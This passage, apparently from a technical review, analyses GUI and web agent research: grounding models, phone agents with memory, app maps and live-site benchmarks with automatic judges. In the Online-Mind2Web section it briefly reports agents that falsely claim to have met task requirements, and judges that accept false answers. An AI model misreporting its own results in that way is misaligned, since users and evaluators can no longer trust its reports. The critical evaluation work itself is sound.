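SeeAct-V did well to match or beat the earlier methods with less information. But the paper's abstract says that agents with UGround outperform the state of the art, and in online tests that was barely true of the original model. The difference on AndroidWorld was less than one task out of 116. On Mind2Web-Live, with GPT-4o planning, SeeAct-V completed 19.2% of tasks, compared with 22.1% for the text-based agent.

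The gain on Multimodal-Mind2Web came from unfamiliar websites. SeeAct's candidate list scored slightly higher than UGround for new tasks on familiar sites (46.4% against 45.1%), but on new sites it fell to 38.0% while UGround stayed at 44.7%. SeeAct's ranker, unlike UGround, had been trained on Mind2Web's sites. AndroidControl was less new to UGround, whose training data included 47,000 elements from that collection.

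OmniACT comes closest to a comparison with Mobile-Agent's approach. OmniACT's earlier method finds elements through text recognition, icon matching and color detection. Replacing those tools with UGround nearly doubled the score, but SeeClick, another trained grounding model, scored 28.9 in the same role, so most of the gain came from using a trained grounding model rather than from UGround in particular.

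The most persuasive result for whole tasks comes from AndroidWorld. Keeping GPT-4o as the planner and changing only the pointing model, from UGround to UGround-V1-7B, raised the completion rate from 32.8% to 44.0%, a gain of 13 tasks.

### What gets lost in the description

Gou and colleagues also sorted samples of failures by cause. On Multimodal-Mind2Web and AndroidControl, they attributed fewer than one failure in ten to UGround and the rest to the planner. UGround did worse on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screenshots, often because of icons whose meaning a user must already know, such as the stylized dollar sign of the payment app Zelle. AppAgent's exploration was meant to supply that kind of knowledge.

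The finding that UGround caused only 9% of the failures on Multimodal-Mind2Web is hard to reconcile with SeeAct's oracle test. If that is right, perfect pointing would raise GPT-4o's element accuracy from 46.8% to about 51%. Yet when a person did the pointing for SeeAct, 62% to 65% of steps were right, by a stricter measure. The samples and planners differed, so the numbers needn't match exactly. But Gou and colleagues counted a description too vague to identify one element as the planner's error. SeeAct's human helper could read GPT-4V's whole answer and perhaps work out the intended element, whereas UGround receives one phrase without the task. Some of the errors attributed to planning may therefore have arisen because the phrase passed to UGround left out information the planner had.

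A target must therefore be easy to describe. SeeAct's page with three identical "Schedule" buttons is still a problem, because the planner must describe what distinguishes the right one. UGround's training data also contained few such cases, because the program that prepared it dropped text elements with the same wording as another element on the page to avoid ambiguous examples.

The wording of a description can affect whether a model finds a target, even when the target has a clear name. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, tested grounding models on 564 desktop elements, each with four descriptions that meant the same thing. Their own model, trained to cope with varied wording, found 14.8% of the elements with some descriptions but not with others, compared with 17.4% for the general model they started from.

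The second model also needs hardware to run on, and it adds a model call to each click. *OmegaUse* (2026) argues for a single-model agent because errors accumulate as work passes between components. Gou and colleagues had argued for keeping the models separate. The web has over a billion sites, many with their own icons and jargon, and they doubted that any one model could learn them all. Adapting a small grounding model to a new domain is easier than retraining the backbone. Its training data is also easier to collect, since element descriptions and locations can be extracted from web pages automatically, while a model that both plans and points needs recordings of whole tasks.

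### By 2026, many planners could point for themselves

The case for UGround was strongest when planners could hardly locate targets on the screen themselves. On *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional desktop software, GPT-4o scored 0.8% and UGround scored 16.5%. General models have since improved greatly. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.5 at 74.8% in *GUI-Lens*, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives scores for the newest systems. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to both plan and locate targets.

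| Model | Role | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.8% |
| UGround | Grounding only | 16.5% |
| BiGrounder-4B | Grounding only | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 74.8% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | Planning and grounding | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 92.7% |

BiGrounder dates from November 2026 and is a good model for its size, but an agent that used GPT-6 Astra to plan and BiGrounder to find the target on the screen would probably click less accurately than one that used GPT-6 Astra for both.

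UGround is less outdated on phones than its ScreenSpot-Pro scores suggest. Fu and colleagues list results from MMBench-GUI L2, a benchmark that includes phone screens. On its basic Android instructions, UGround-V1-7B hit 93.5% of targets and GPT-5.5 with their cropping method hit 97.5%. On the advanced instructions, which identify a target indirectly, for instance by its function, the scores were 71.0% and 94.4%. UGround's main weakness on phones seems to be understanding which target an instruction refers to.

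Some general models point poorly. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 7.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when asked for a click directly, partly because it received each screenshot shrunk to about 0.65 megapixels. Fu and colleagues had the model choose a region, enlarged it, and repeated this until the model picked a point. The program also supplied a list of detected text and components as optional hints. Gemma's score rose to 69.5% and GPT-5.5's to 87.9%. So a planner that points badly may need a closer look at the screen more than it needs a second model, though each look requires another call.

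Small models still struggle with grounding. *MobileWeave* (2026) attributes 47 of 122 failed AndroidWorld runs by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to grounding errors. In *GroundGUI* (2026), grounding training raised the same model's ScreenSpot-Pro score by 14 points. But the planning model can receive this training itself, and *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, treats separately trained modules such as UGround as a transitional stage.

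Recent papers that report gains from a separate grounding model often pair it with an old planner. *GoClick* (2026) found that a lightweight grounding model made GPT-4o's clicks much more accurate, and Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4o in their agent tests. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a separate grounding model helps a planner that can already locate targets on the screen.

*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) paired the same iPhone planner with different grounding models. A 3-billion-parameter specialist, with Google's general-purpose Gemini-3.5-Flash handling only the swipes, scored 16.7% on apps like those in its training data, while Gemini alone scored 14.7%. On a set of synthetic apps, the specialist alone scored 3.0% and Gemini 4.5%. The differences are small, but they are consistent with a modest role for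 separate grounding models, as a way to locate targets with little compute in apps like those they were trained on.

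## Early 2025: Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgentX reuse past experience

Mobile-Agent-v2 discarded its notes when a task ended, so it would probably have as much trouble finding the same button the next time. Two phone agents of early 2025 added long-term memory, or knowledge kept from one task to the next. Mobile-Agent-E, released in January, writes advice and short routines for itself after each task. AppAgentX, released in March, turns sequences of taps that it often repeats into single actions. AppAgent's exploration document was also long-term memory, but AppAgent wrote it in a separate phase before taking requests, while the new agents learn from the tasks they carry out. Good evidence shows that this saves time, but the evidence that it makes the agents succeed more often is weaker.

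### A Manager that plans ahead

In *Mobile-Agent-E*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide each step among five agents.

| Agent | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Request, screenshot, previous plan and subgoal, progress, notes, Shortcuts | Updated plan and next subgoal |
| Perceptor | Screenshot | List of texts and icons with their coordinates |
| Operator | Request, screenshot, Perceptor's list, plan, subgoal, progress, notes, last five actions and recent errors, Tips, Shortcuts | Next action |
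| Action Reflector | Request, screens before and after the action, the action, subgoal, progress | Verdict and updated progress, plus a likely cause and remedy if the action failed |
| Notetaker | Request, new screen, plan, subgoal, progress, old notes | Updated notes |

The Perceptor is a set of screen-reading tools much like those in v2. The other four agents are prompts to the same multimodal model.

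Mobile-Agent-E mainly changes the planning. In v2, the planning agent only summarized finished work. Mobile-Agent-E moves that job to the Action Reflector and has the Manager plan the remaining steps. Suppose the user wants the cheapest Nintendo Switch controller from Amazon, Walmart or Best Buy. The Manager might plan to check each shop in turn and then return to the lowest price, with "find the price at Walmart" as the current subgoal. The Operator then only has to decide to tap the search box and locate it. v2 did not have this split between planner and executor. The Manager sees the screenshot but not the list of coordinates, because Wang and colleagues expected such detail to interfere with planning.

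The Operator gets the first chance to correct a mistake. After two failed actions in a row, the program raises a flag and adds the recent errors to the Manager's usual inputs. In one run, the agent had to check whether ribeye steak, fresh oranges or toilet paper were on sale at Walmart. It searched for the steak, then typed the next query without clearing the first. The Action Reflector reported the error, but the Operator failed again. The Manager then replaced the subgoal with detailed steps, and the Operator began by tapping the "x" that clears the search box. In the published test, a third failure in a row ended the run, so the Manager had only one chance to correct the problem.

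### Tips and Shortcuts

After each task, two more agents called Experience Reflectors read the request, the final plan and the full history of actions and errors. One updates the Tips, which are general advice in plain language. The other proposes Shortcuts, named sequences of operations that the Operator can call as single actions. Each Shortcut has a precondition that describes what must be on the screen before the Operator may use it.

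The Shortcut Tap_Type_and_Enter takes a position and some text:

- **Precondition:** the screen shows a text box with nothing typed in it
- **Operations:** Tap(x, y), then Type(text), then Enter()

If Maria's chat is open and the app sends messages with the Enter key, the Operator could call this Shortcut with the position of the text box and the words "I'm running ten minutes late". The program would then tap, type and send without calling the model between actions, so the five-action task would need three decisions instead of five. The precondition matters because the Shortcut does not clear old text, and leaving old text in place was the mistake in the Walmart search.

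Wang and colleagues wrote Tap_Type_and_Enter themselves and gave it to the agent at the start, so even the version of Mobile-Agent-E that doesn't learn can use it. Over 25 tasks with GPT-4o, the learning version added six Shortcuts and 55 Tips. Some Tips are specific lessons, such as clearing an old query before typing a new one. Many others are advice anyone might give in advance, such as double-checking information before saving it. Tips are less tied to particular screens than AppAgent's notes on individual buttons.

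### Mobile-Eval-E: 25 longer tasks

Wang and colleagues wrote Mobile-Eval-E because their earlier tests had become too easy. It has 25 tasks across 15 apps, with five tasks in each of five areas such as shopping and travel planning. Nineteen of the tasks involve more than one app. A task needs 14.6 operations on average, compared with 5.6 in the original Mobile-Eval.

Many of the tasks have no single right answer. One asks for a day's itinerary in Palo Alto for somebody who loves museums and dislikes seafood. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a list of criteria for each task, such as opening Tripadvisor and viewing several attractions. The satisfaction score is the share of these criteria that a person judged the agent to have met, not the share of tasks it completed.

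All the agents below ran on GPT-4o. A run counts as a breakdown if it ended without the agent choosing to stop, for instance because the agent reached 40 steps or kept repeating an action.

| Agent | Satisfaction score | Correct actions | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | 25.2% | 60.7% | 24 of 25 |
| Mobile-Agent | 45.5% | 69.8% | 17 of 25 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 53.0% | 73.2% | 13 of 25 |
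| Mobile-Agent-E | 75.1% | 85.9% | 8 of 25 |
| Mobile-Agent-E with learning | 86.9% | 90.4% | 3 of 25 |

AppAgent's score is weak evidence of how well it works as designed, because AppAgent ran without its exploration phase and received only the general Tips that Mobile-Agent-E started with, such as closing pop-up windows.

The comparison with v2 is much fairer. Wang and colleagues gave v2 the same screen-reading tools, basic operations and starting Tips as Mobile-Agent-E, so the screen reading stayed the same, unlike in the upgrade to v2. Some differences remain besides the Manager. For example, Wang and colleagues do not list Tap_Type_and_Enter as shared with v2.

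The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the backbone.

| Backbone | v2 | E without learning | E with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.9% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 75.1% | 86.9% |
| Average | 58.2% | 73.8% | 80.4% |

Wang and colleagues report two different gains of 22.1 points over v2. One is the gain with GPT-4o and no learning (75.1 − 53.0). The other is the average gain across the three backbones with learning (80.4 − 58.2, which is 22.1 before the averages are rounded). Without learning, the average gain is 15.6 points. Their introduction lists the 6.5 points from learning after the average gain of 22.1, as if they were additional, but the 22.1 already includes them.

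With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new division of roles added only 4.6 points. Claude had already done well in v2, so it may have needed less help with planning. The roles still raised its share of correct actions from 76.4% to 91.1% and cut breakdowns from eight to three.

### How much the agent learned

Learning added 11.8 points with GPT-4o, 7.5 with Claude and 0.3 with Gemini. But the agent did the five tasks in each area in order, and after each one the Experience Reflectors received the remaining requests, an advantage that a real agent would not have. After the agent found a late-night Korean restaurant, for instance, the Reflectors could write Tips for the next restaurant tasks.

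Wang and colleagues found that the benefit tended to be larger for later tasks, as one would expect if the agent was accumulating useful knowledge. However, the Reflectors had also been given the later requests more often in advance. They had received the fifth request in an area four times before the agent began that task. We therefore can't tell from the order alone whether the agent was learning from earlier tasks or benefiting from this preparation. In a separate demonstration, the agent selected relevant Tips and Shortcuts from its full memory and used them to complete a new kind of task. This is closer to ordinary use, but it is only one example.

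The Tips probably contributed more than the new Shortcuts. With GPT-4o, Shortcuts made up 12.4% of the Operator's actions before learning, when Tap_Type_and_Enter was the only one available, and 14.4% afterwards. On tasks where the agent used none of its new Shortcuts, the satisfaction score still rose from 79.7% to 87.5%.

Several of the six new Shortcuts were also poor:

- Switch_App_And_Search opens the list of running apps but leaves out the tap that enters the chosen app, so it starts searching on the wrong screen.
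- Search_Location_in_Maps has an unnecessary tap at the end.
- Swipe_to_Reveal_Content contains a single swipe, so it saves nothing.
- Create_New_Note always taps the same fixed coordinates, which would miss the button on a phone with a different layout.

Even a correct Shortcut can fail if the Operator misreads the screen. In one case, the agent called a search Shortcut from the app switcher, before returning to Walmart. Wang and colleagues left repairing faulty Shortcuts to future work. *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026) adds a revision step to a similar kind of memory. A model compares each new lesson with similar old ones, then adds it, merges it into an existing entry or replaces that entry with it. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) does not store routines that consist of one action, which would have excluded the single swipe.

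Shortcuts made up for some of the time that the extra agents added. With GPT-4o, v2 spent 12.3 seconds of model time per operation, while Mobile-Agent-E spent 17.4 seconds without learning and 14.9 with it. Total time per operation was 43.5 seconds for v2, against 30.1 and 27.4 for Mobile-Agent-E, but v2's total was probably high mainly because of a slow computer. Subtracting the model time leaves 31.2 seconds for v2 to read the screen and only about 13 for Mobile-Agent-E, even though the two used the same screen-reading tools and v2 needed only 16 or 17 seconds for this with the other backbones.

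### Retests by other groups

Other groups have confirmed that Mobile-Agent-E is better than v2, but disagree on by how much. *MobileRAG* (2025) ran all three Mobile-Agent versions with the same operations and screen-reading tools, and Mobile-Agent-E led on every measure. *PSPA-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on personalised requests and found much smaller differences. On the simplest tasks, AppAgent completed 65.4% of the required steps, v2 67.4% and Mobile-Agent-E 69.5%. On the most complex tasks, the figures were 37.3%, 43.5% and 46.8%, and Mobile-Agent-E took 717 seconds and cost $1.69 per task, compared with 293 seconds and $0.50 for AppAgent.

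Nie and colleagues also let the agents practise on other tasks first. Mobile-Agent-E then completed about 7 percentage points more of the steps in simple and medium tasks, but only 2 points more in complex ones. AppAgent hardly changed. Mobile-Agent-v2 improved by 3 to 5 points, which is puzzling because its published design keeps notes for only one task. Nie and colleagues nevertheless class it as an agent with persistent memory.

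Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, *MemGUI-Bench*, on SeeAct as well as the phone agents. Most of its 128 tasks require an agent to carry information between screens or apps, and a person needs 36 steps per task on average. Every agent in the table below used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Solved on first try | Solved within three tries | Tokens per step |
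|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 3 | 7 | 10,720 |
| AppAgent | 4 | 12 | 6,640 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 4 | 5 | 54,720 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 7 | 13 | 56,400 |
| M3A | 42 | 61 | 12,960 |

Mobile-Agent-E did best of the first four, but all seven of its first-try successes were on single-app tasks. Even with three tries, it completed only one of the 100 cross-app tasks, the kind that makes up most of Mobile-Eval-E. Longer tasks and the lack of partial credit probably explain much of the contrast with its Mobile-Eval-E results. M3A, which also receives Android's structured data, solved six times as many tasks as Mobile-Agent-E with less than a quarter of the tokens. SeeAct was far from its original setting, since it is a web agent and here worked from the UI tree without screenshots.

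With three tries instead of one, Mobile-Agent-E completed six more tasks and AppAgent eight more, even though Liu and colleagues class AppAgent as having no long-term memory. They take Mobile-Agent-E's improvement as a sign of learning, but some of it may be luck, since some tasks succeed on a second attempt by chance.

Their better evidence comes from testing another agent, Agent-S2, with and without its long-term memory, which stores lessons from both successes and failures. On a sample of 40 tasks, it solved 18 within three tries with the memory and 10 without it. On the first try, it solved 11 with the memory and 7 without it. So long-term memory can raise success as well as speed, at least in an agent that is already fairly capable.

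### AppAgentX turns routines into single actions

In *AppAgentX*, Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) focus on making agents faster. They point out that an agent wastes time if it reasons separately about tapping a search box, typing a query and pressing the search button. A traditional script performs such a sequence at once, but can't adapt when something changes. The researchers wanted the agent to write small scripts for the routine parts of a task and reason about the rest.

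The agent reads the screen with OmniParser, which finds the elements in a screenshot, and starts with AppAgent's basic actions, such as tapping and swiping. As it works, it stores each screen as a "page node" and each element it uses as an "element node", and links the nodes in the order of the run. Each element node contains a numerical representation of the element's appearance so that the agent can recognise it later.

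After the task, the program cuts the stored run into overlapping triples, each with a starting page, an action and a resulting page. Sending the message to Maria would produce these two, among others:

- the list of conversations → tap Maria's row → the chat
- the chat → tap the text box → the chat with the keyboard open

The language model describes the pages and elements in each triple. Because the chat appears in both triples, the model describes it twice and then merges the two descriptions.

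Next, the model judges whether the task contains a routine sequence. If so, it reads the stored run and writes a "shortcut node", which specifies when the shortcut applies and which basic actions it replaces. Jiang and colleagues write the enlarged action space as

*A*(evolved) = *A*(basic) ∪ {*ã*}

where *ã* is the new higher-level action. The basic actions all remain available.

On a later task, the program compares the elements on the screen with the stored pictures. If an element matches one that belongs to a shortcut, the model checks whether the shortcut suits the task and, if so, fills in details such as the text to type. The program then runs the whole sequence. If the match was wrong or the app responds unexpectedly, the agent goes back to choosing basic actions one by one.

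Mobile-Agent-E instead lets the model choose from a list of Shortcuts. The Shortcut Tap_Type_and_Enter can work in any app with an empty text box, while an AppAgentX shortcut depends on finding an element that looks like one it has used before.

### What the shortcuts improved

Jiang and colleagues first tested the parts of their system on AppAgent's original benchmark, with GPT-4o as the backbone. They used 50 tasks and ran each five times.

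| Version | Steps per task | Seconds per step | Tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without memory | 10.8 | 26 | 6,720 | 16.9% |
| AppAgent, with notes on elements | 9.3 | 24 | 8,460 | 69.7% |
| AppAgentX without shortcuts | 9.1 | 23 | 9,260 | 70.8% |
| AppAgentX with shortcuts | 5.7 | 16 | 4,940 | 71.4% |

Multiplying steps per task by seconds per step gives about 223 seconds per task for AppAgent and 91 for AppAgentX. The shortcuts account for nearly all of this reduction and also cut token use almost in half. They raised the success rate by only 0.6 points. Jiang and colleagues credit their new form of memory with lifting success from 16.9% to 70.8%, but AppAgent had already reached 69.7% with its older notes on interface elements.

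AppAgentX was faster and much more successful on three larger benchmarks: AutoDroid's task set (here called DroidTask), AndroidWorld, and Android Agent Arena, which uses popular third-party apps.

| Benchmark | Tasks | AppAgent success | AppAgentX success | AppAgent time | AppAgentX time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidTask | 158 | 46.3% | 88.2% | 106 seconds | 56 seconds |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 41.7% | 62.5% | 147 seconds | 60 seconds |
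| Android Agent Arena | 201 | 10.3% | 39.3% | 135 seconds | 48 seconds |

The times are per task and include only tasks that both agents completed, so AppAgentX did not become faster by giving up early.

The gains in success are harder to explain. They range from 21 to 42 points on these benchmarks, compared with less than two points on AppAgent's own tasks. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the part-by-part test here, so the improvement could come from the shortcuts, the richer memory or the different way of reading the screen. AppAgentX may also have benefited from practice on the same tasks, because they ran the larger sets twice and do not say whether the second run could use memories from the first.

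The paper also reports that AppAgentX takes 17.5 seconds per step on GPT-4o, against 43.5 for Mobile-Agent-v2. But the v2 times, including the suspiciously slow 43.5 seconds, are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' table and come from a different setup. The comparison with AppAgent is much more reliable.

### From notes about buttons to maps of apps

AppAgent's notes and AppAgentX's shortcuts both start from an element already on the screen, so they are less useful when the right button is several screens away. Several groups in 2026 therefore had agents explore an app and build a map of its screens and the actions that connect them. *UI-KOBE* (2026) groups screens by function, so all search results pages count as one place even when their results differ. *GraphPilot* (2026) gives the model such a map and has it plan the whole sequence of steps at once. To start a stopwatch, for example,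 the model can read from the map that a button on the clock page leads to the stopwatch page.

*Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether maps help. Its system, TAG-Nav, explores without a particular task and records a description of each screen it finds, the requests that screen can serve and the main screens on the way there. When a request arrives, TAG-Nav looks up the most suitable screen and adds its record to the agent's prompt. The agent needs no retraining.

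They tested TAG-Nav on 84 tasks in six apps and counted only whether the agent reached the right screen. If the user wants an alarm for 7 am, the agent succeeds when it opens the page for creating an alarm. The results therefore aren't comparable with the task success rates above. In the table, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a small model trained to operate screens, and Qwen-VL-Max is a general multimodal model.

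| Map | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 (52.4%) | 50 (59.5%) |
| From random exploration | 54 (64.3%) | 54 (64.3%) |
| From TAG-Nav's exploration | 49 (58.3%) | 60 (71.4%) |
| From exploration by hand | 59 (70.2%) | 56 (66.7%) |

Every map improved the result, but the gains from TAG-Nav's own maps could be due to chance. Their *p*-values are 0.38 for UI-TARS and 0.08 for Qwen. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the map had no effect. Only the hand-made map with UI-TARS shows a clear gain (*p* = 0.0007). With UI-TARS, random exploration did better than TAG-Nav's more systematic method. That ranking is also uncertain, partly because some of the random and hand-made results used records from a different map of the same app.

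The quality of the routes seems to matter. When Orsini and colleagues kept the destinations TAG-Nav had chosen but replaced its routes with hand-made ones, Qwen reached 79.8% of the right screens, up from 71.4%. Of the 48 TAG-Nav failures they classified, 22 came from retrieving the wrong screen as the destination. The maps also contained only 55 of the 84 target screens, although an agent can sometimes find a screen without help.

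A map can go out of date when the app changes. Orsini and colleagues recommend exploring again after a large update. They tried to measure the effect of updates on two apps, but the full records gave no benefit even before the update, so they couldn't tell how quickly a map becomes less useful.

### Training a model to take notes

The other development of 2026 concerns working memory, which Mobile-Agent-E assigns to its Notetaker. A single trained model usually has no such component and keeps only a few recent screenshots, so it loses any price or code it did not write down when the old screenshots are dropped. *STAMP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of the Mobile-Agent team, trains a model to write the necessary notes itself.

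Stamp-GUI is a model that writes a separate memory text whenever it decides that something is worth keeping. Its training used software-generated apps and tasks in which a piece of information appears on one screen and is needed several steps later. Because the software placed the information there, what the model should write down and when were known in advance. The model first learned from 4,194 recorded runs, then practised in 356 artificial environments, with rewards for completing tasks and for keeping accurate notes.

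| Test, first attempt | Before training | Stamp-GUI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to take notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-World | 44.9% | 75.3% | 59.1% |
| AndroidWorld-M | 10.3% | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Version of MemGUI-Bench | 19.7% | 23.4% | 63.0% |

Memory-World uses the same kind of artificial apps as the training, which makes the large gain on it less impressive. Claude completed fewer tasks there than Stamp-GUI, but its notes were more accurate (95.2% against 77.9%). AndroidWorld-M is closer to real use but has only 13 tasks at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, where the agent gets no extra help, Stamp-GUI completed two tasks and its untrained version completed one.

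An agent may not need to select what to record if its model's context is long enough. When Liu and colleagues let M3A keep its entire conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, first-try successes on their 128 tasks rose from 42 to 66. *SE-GA* (2026) instead gives the model only recent actions, on the grounds that old ones use tokens and can mislead it.

Stamp-GUI's notes still last for only one task. *MemU-Bench* (2026) tests longer-term memory. The agent receives a record of a user's past screens and taps, with gaps of up to a day between them, and must condense it into a memory. It then gets a deliberately vague request and must fill in the missing details from that memory.

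## April 2025: web agents are retested on live sites

At the start of 2025, web agents seemed well ahead of phone agents. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source framework from late 2024, and Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. In April 2025, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on 300 new live tasks and had people judge the results. Browser Use completed 30% of the tasks and Operator 61%.

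### Why 90% on WebVoyager was misleading

The WebVoyager team built a benchmark of the same name to test its agent. It has 643 tasks on 15 websites, according to Steel.dev, which tracks agents' published scores. The team had a language model generate tasks from modified Mind2Web examples. Xue and colleagues found most of the tasks simple, requiring little navigation within a site.

To measure this, they wrote a program that turns the task into a Google query, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded on 51 of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

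The Google shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though. An agent that solved all 51 of those tasks and 30% of the rest would score about 66%. To reach 90%, it would have to solve 39 of the other 49, or 80%. So either the remaining tasks were also easy or the scoring was too generous, and there is good evidence for the latter.

WebVoyager's automatic judge is a multimodal model that reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. When Xue and colleagues applied it to runs that people had also judged, its verdicts matched the human ones only 74% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, and 79% with the later o4-mini. Its main error was accepting false answers. In one run, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but its list included cars in Wisconsin and California. Browser Use's 89% score on WebVoyager came from this kind of judging.

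### 300 tasks on 136 websites

The new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, builds on Mind2Web's recorded tasks. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of them and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier online version and wrote 75 new ones. They excluded vague tasks and websites protected by CAPTCHAs.

A task's difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed to complete it. The examples below come from *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, a post by Browser Use co-founder Müller.

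| Level | Steps for a person | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 83 | Open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 | Find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month |
| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | Find the cheapest hotel, flight and car package for a family of three, with free breakfast and a spa |

Each run starts on a given website, with an instruction in the prompt not to use Google Search. Xue and colleagues let their search program use Google Search anyway. It solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

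At least two people judged every run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

### Six agents, and a tie with SeeAct

SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use ran on GPT-4o. Anthropic's two versions of Claude Computer Use ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Operator ran on OpenAI's own computer-use model.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
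| Agent-E | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Browser Use | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| Operator | 83.1% | about 58% | about 43% | 61.3% |

The totals are from the paper, and most of the breakdown is from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* list. Operator's medium and hard figures are calculated from its total and the average drop between levels.

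Xue and colleagues stress that most of the newer agents did not beat SeeAct, which dates from January 2024 and came from their own university. But SeeAct led Browser Use by only two tasks out of 300, and it ran on a model from August 2024, not on the original GPT-4V. A fairer reading is that three frameworks did about equally well with the same backbone, so a year of work on frameworks had produced no measurable gain on these tasks.

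The agents also had different step limits. The three that used GPT-4o were limited to 25 steps, and Claude 3.7 to 50. Operator, which ran in OpenAI's own remote browser, often produced more than 100 screenshots. A limit of 25 is tight for a task that takes a person 11 steps or more, so the older agents may have failed some of the hard tasks because of it. The limit can't explain much of the gap on the easy tasks, where 25 steps was at least five times what a person needed.

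### Wrong filters and endless searching

Errors with filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's failures. For example, when asked to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012. It also had trouble with time sliders. Navigation errors made up another 19.6%. The remaining failures were skipped steps (such as not pressing "Submit"), misunderstood tasks, and rare cases.

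Operator's errors came partly from one of its strengths, which was using filters where other agents typed everything into a search box. When asked for the cheapest Samsung or LG monitors of a certain size with a 4K IPS display, three of the other agents each made one loose keyword search. Operator also checked its own work. While looking for a black blazer on Uniqlo's site, it clicked on blue by mistake, then noticed and corrected the color. The other agents were more likely to repeat an action that wasn't working, stop early, or claim to have met a requirement when they hadn't.

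Xue and colleagues measured how directly each agent worked by averaging, over its successful tasks,

*E* = steps taken by the agent ÷ steps taken by a person

Operator's *E* was 2.6, and the other agents' values were around 1. Operator explored a site until it found a way through, which took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The others tended to commit to one route and get stuck if it led nowhere. An efficiency score that counts only successes overstates the efficiency of such agents, because it leaves out every run in which the first route was wrong.

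### WebJudge, a model that scores other agents

Having people judge 300 runs per agent is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It works in three steps, illustrated here with the Mercedes task:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, here used Mercedes-Benz cars, model years 2004 to 2012, and sorting by highest price.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3.
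3. It reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The second step is meant to fix a problem with older judges. Some used only the last screenshot and missed earlier events, while WebVoyager's judge used every screenshot and did worse as runs grew longer. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer, so a false claim there can't affect the verdict.

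With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, on average. Its success rates were off by only 3.8 percentage points because some of its mistakes cancel out. For Operator, the published figures imply that WebJudge marked as failures about 29 runs that people had judged successful, and made the opposite mistake on about 20. Its count of successes was therefore only nine too low, although nearly one in six of its verdicts was wrong.

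The agreement figure may be slightly too high. WebJudge's prompt lists examples of failure, including a filter set to 2001–2012 when the task required 2004–2012. Operator made this same mistake, so Xue and colleagues seem to have adjusted the prompt using some of the runs they then scored. They also tried a more general prompt on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs from five other benchmarks. People agreed with 82% of the passes WebJudge gave there, but it recognized only 48% of the runs that people counted as successes.

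This strictness mattered more as agents improved. Steel.dev lists both kinds of score for several agents from 2025, mostly as reported by Yutori, which makes Navigator.

| Agent | Judged by people | Judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, November 2025 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge scored three of the four agents 12 to 14 points lower than people did, but it scored Claude 4.5 four points higher. As a result, the order of the two Claude models depends on whether WebJudge or people do the scoring.

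*WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that uses both screenshots and the requests a page sends to its server, which show whether a filter took effect. The judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time on runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. It also used a newer model, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

### Separating the framework from the backbone

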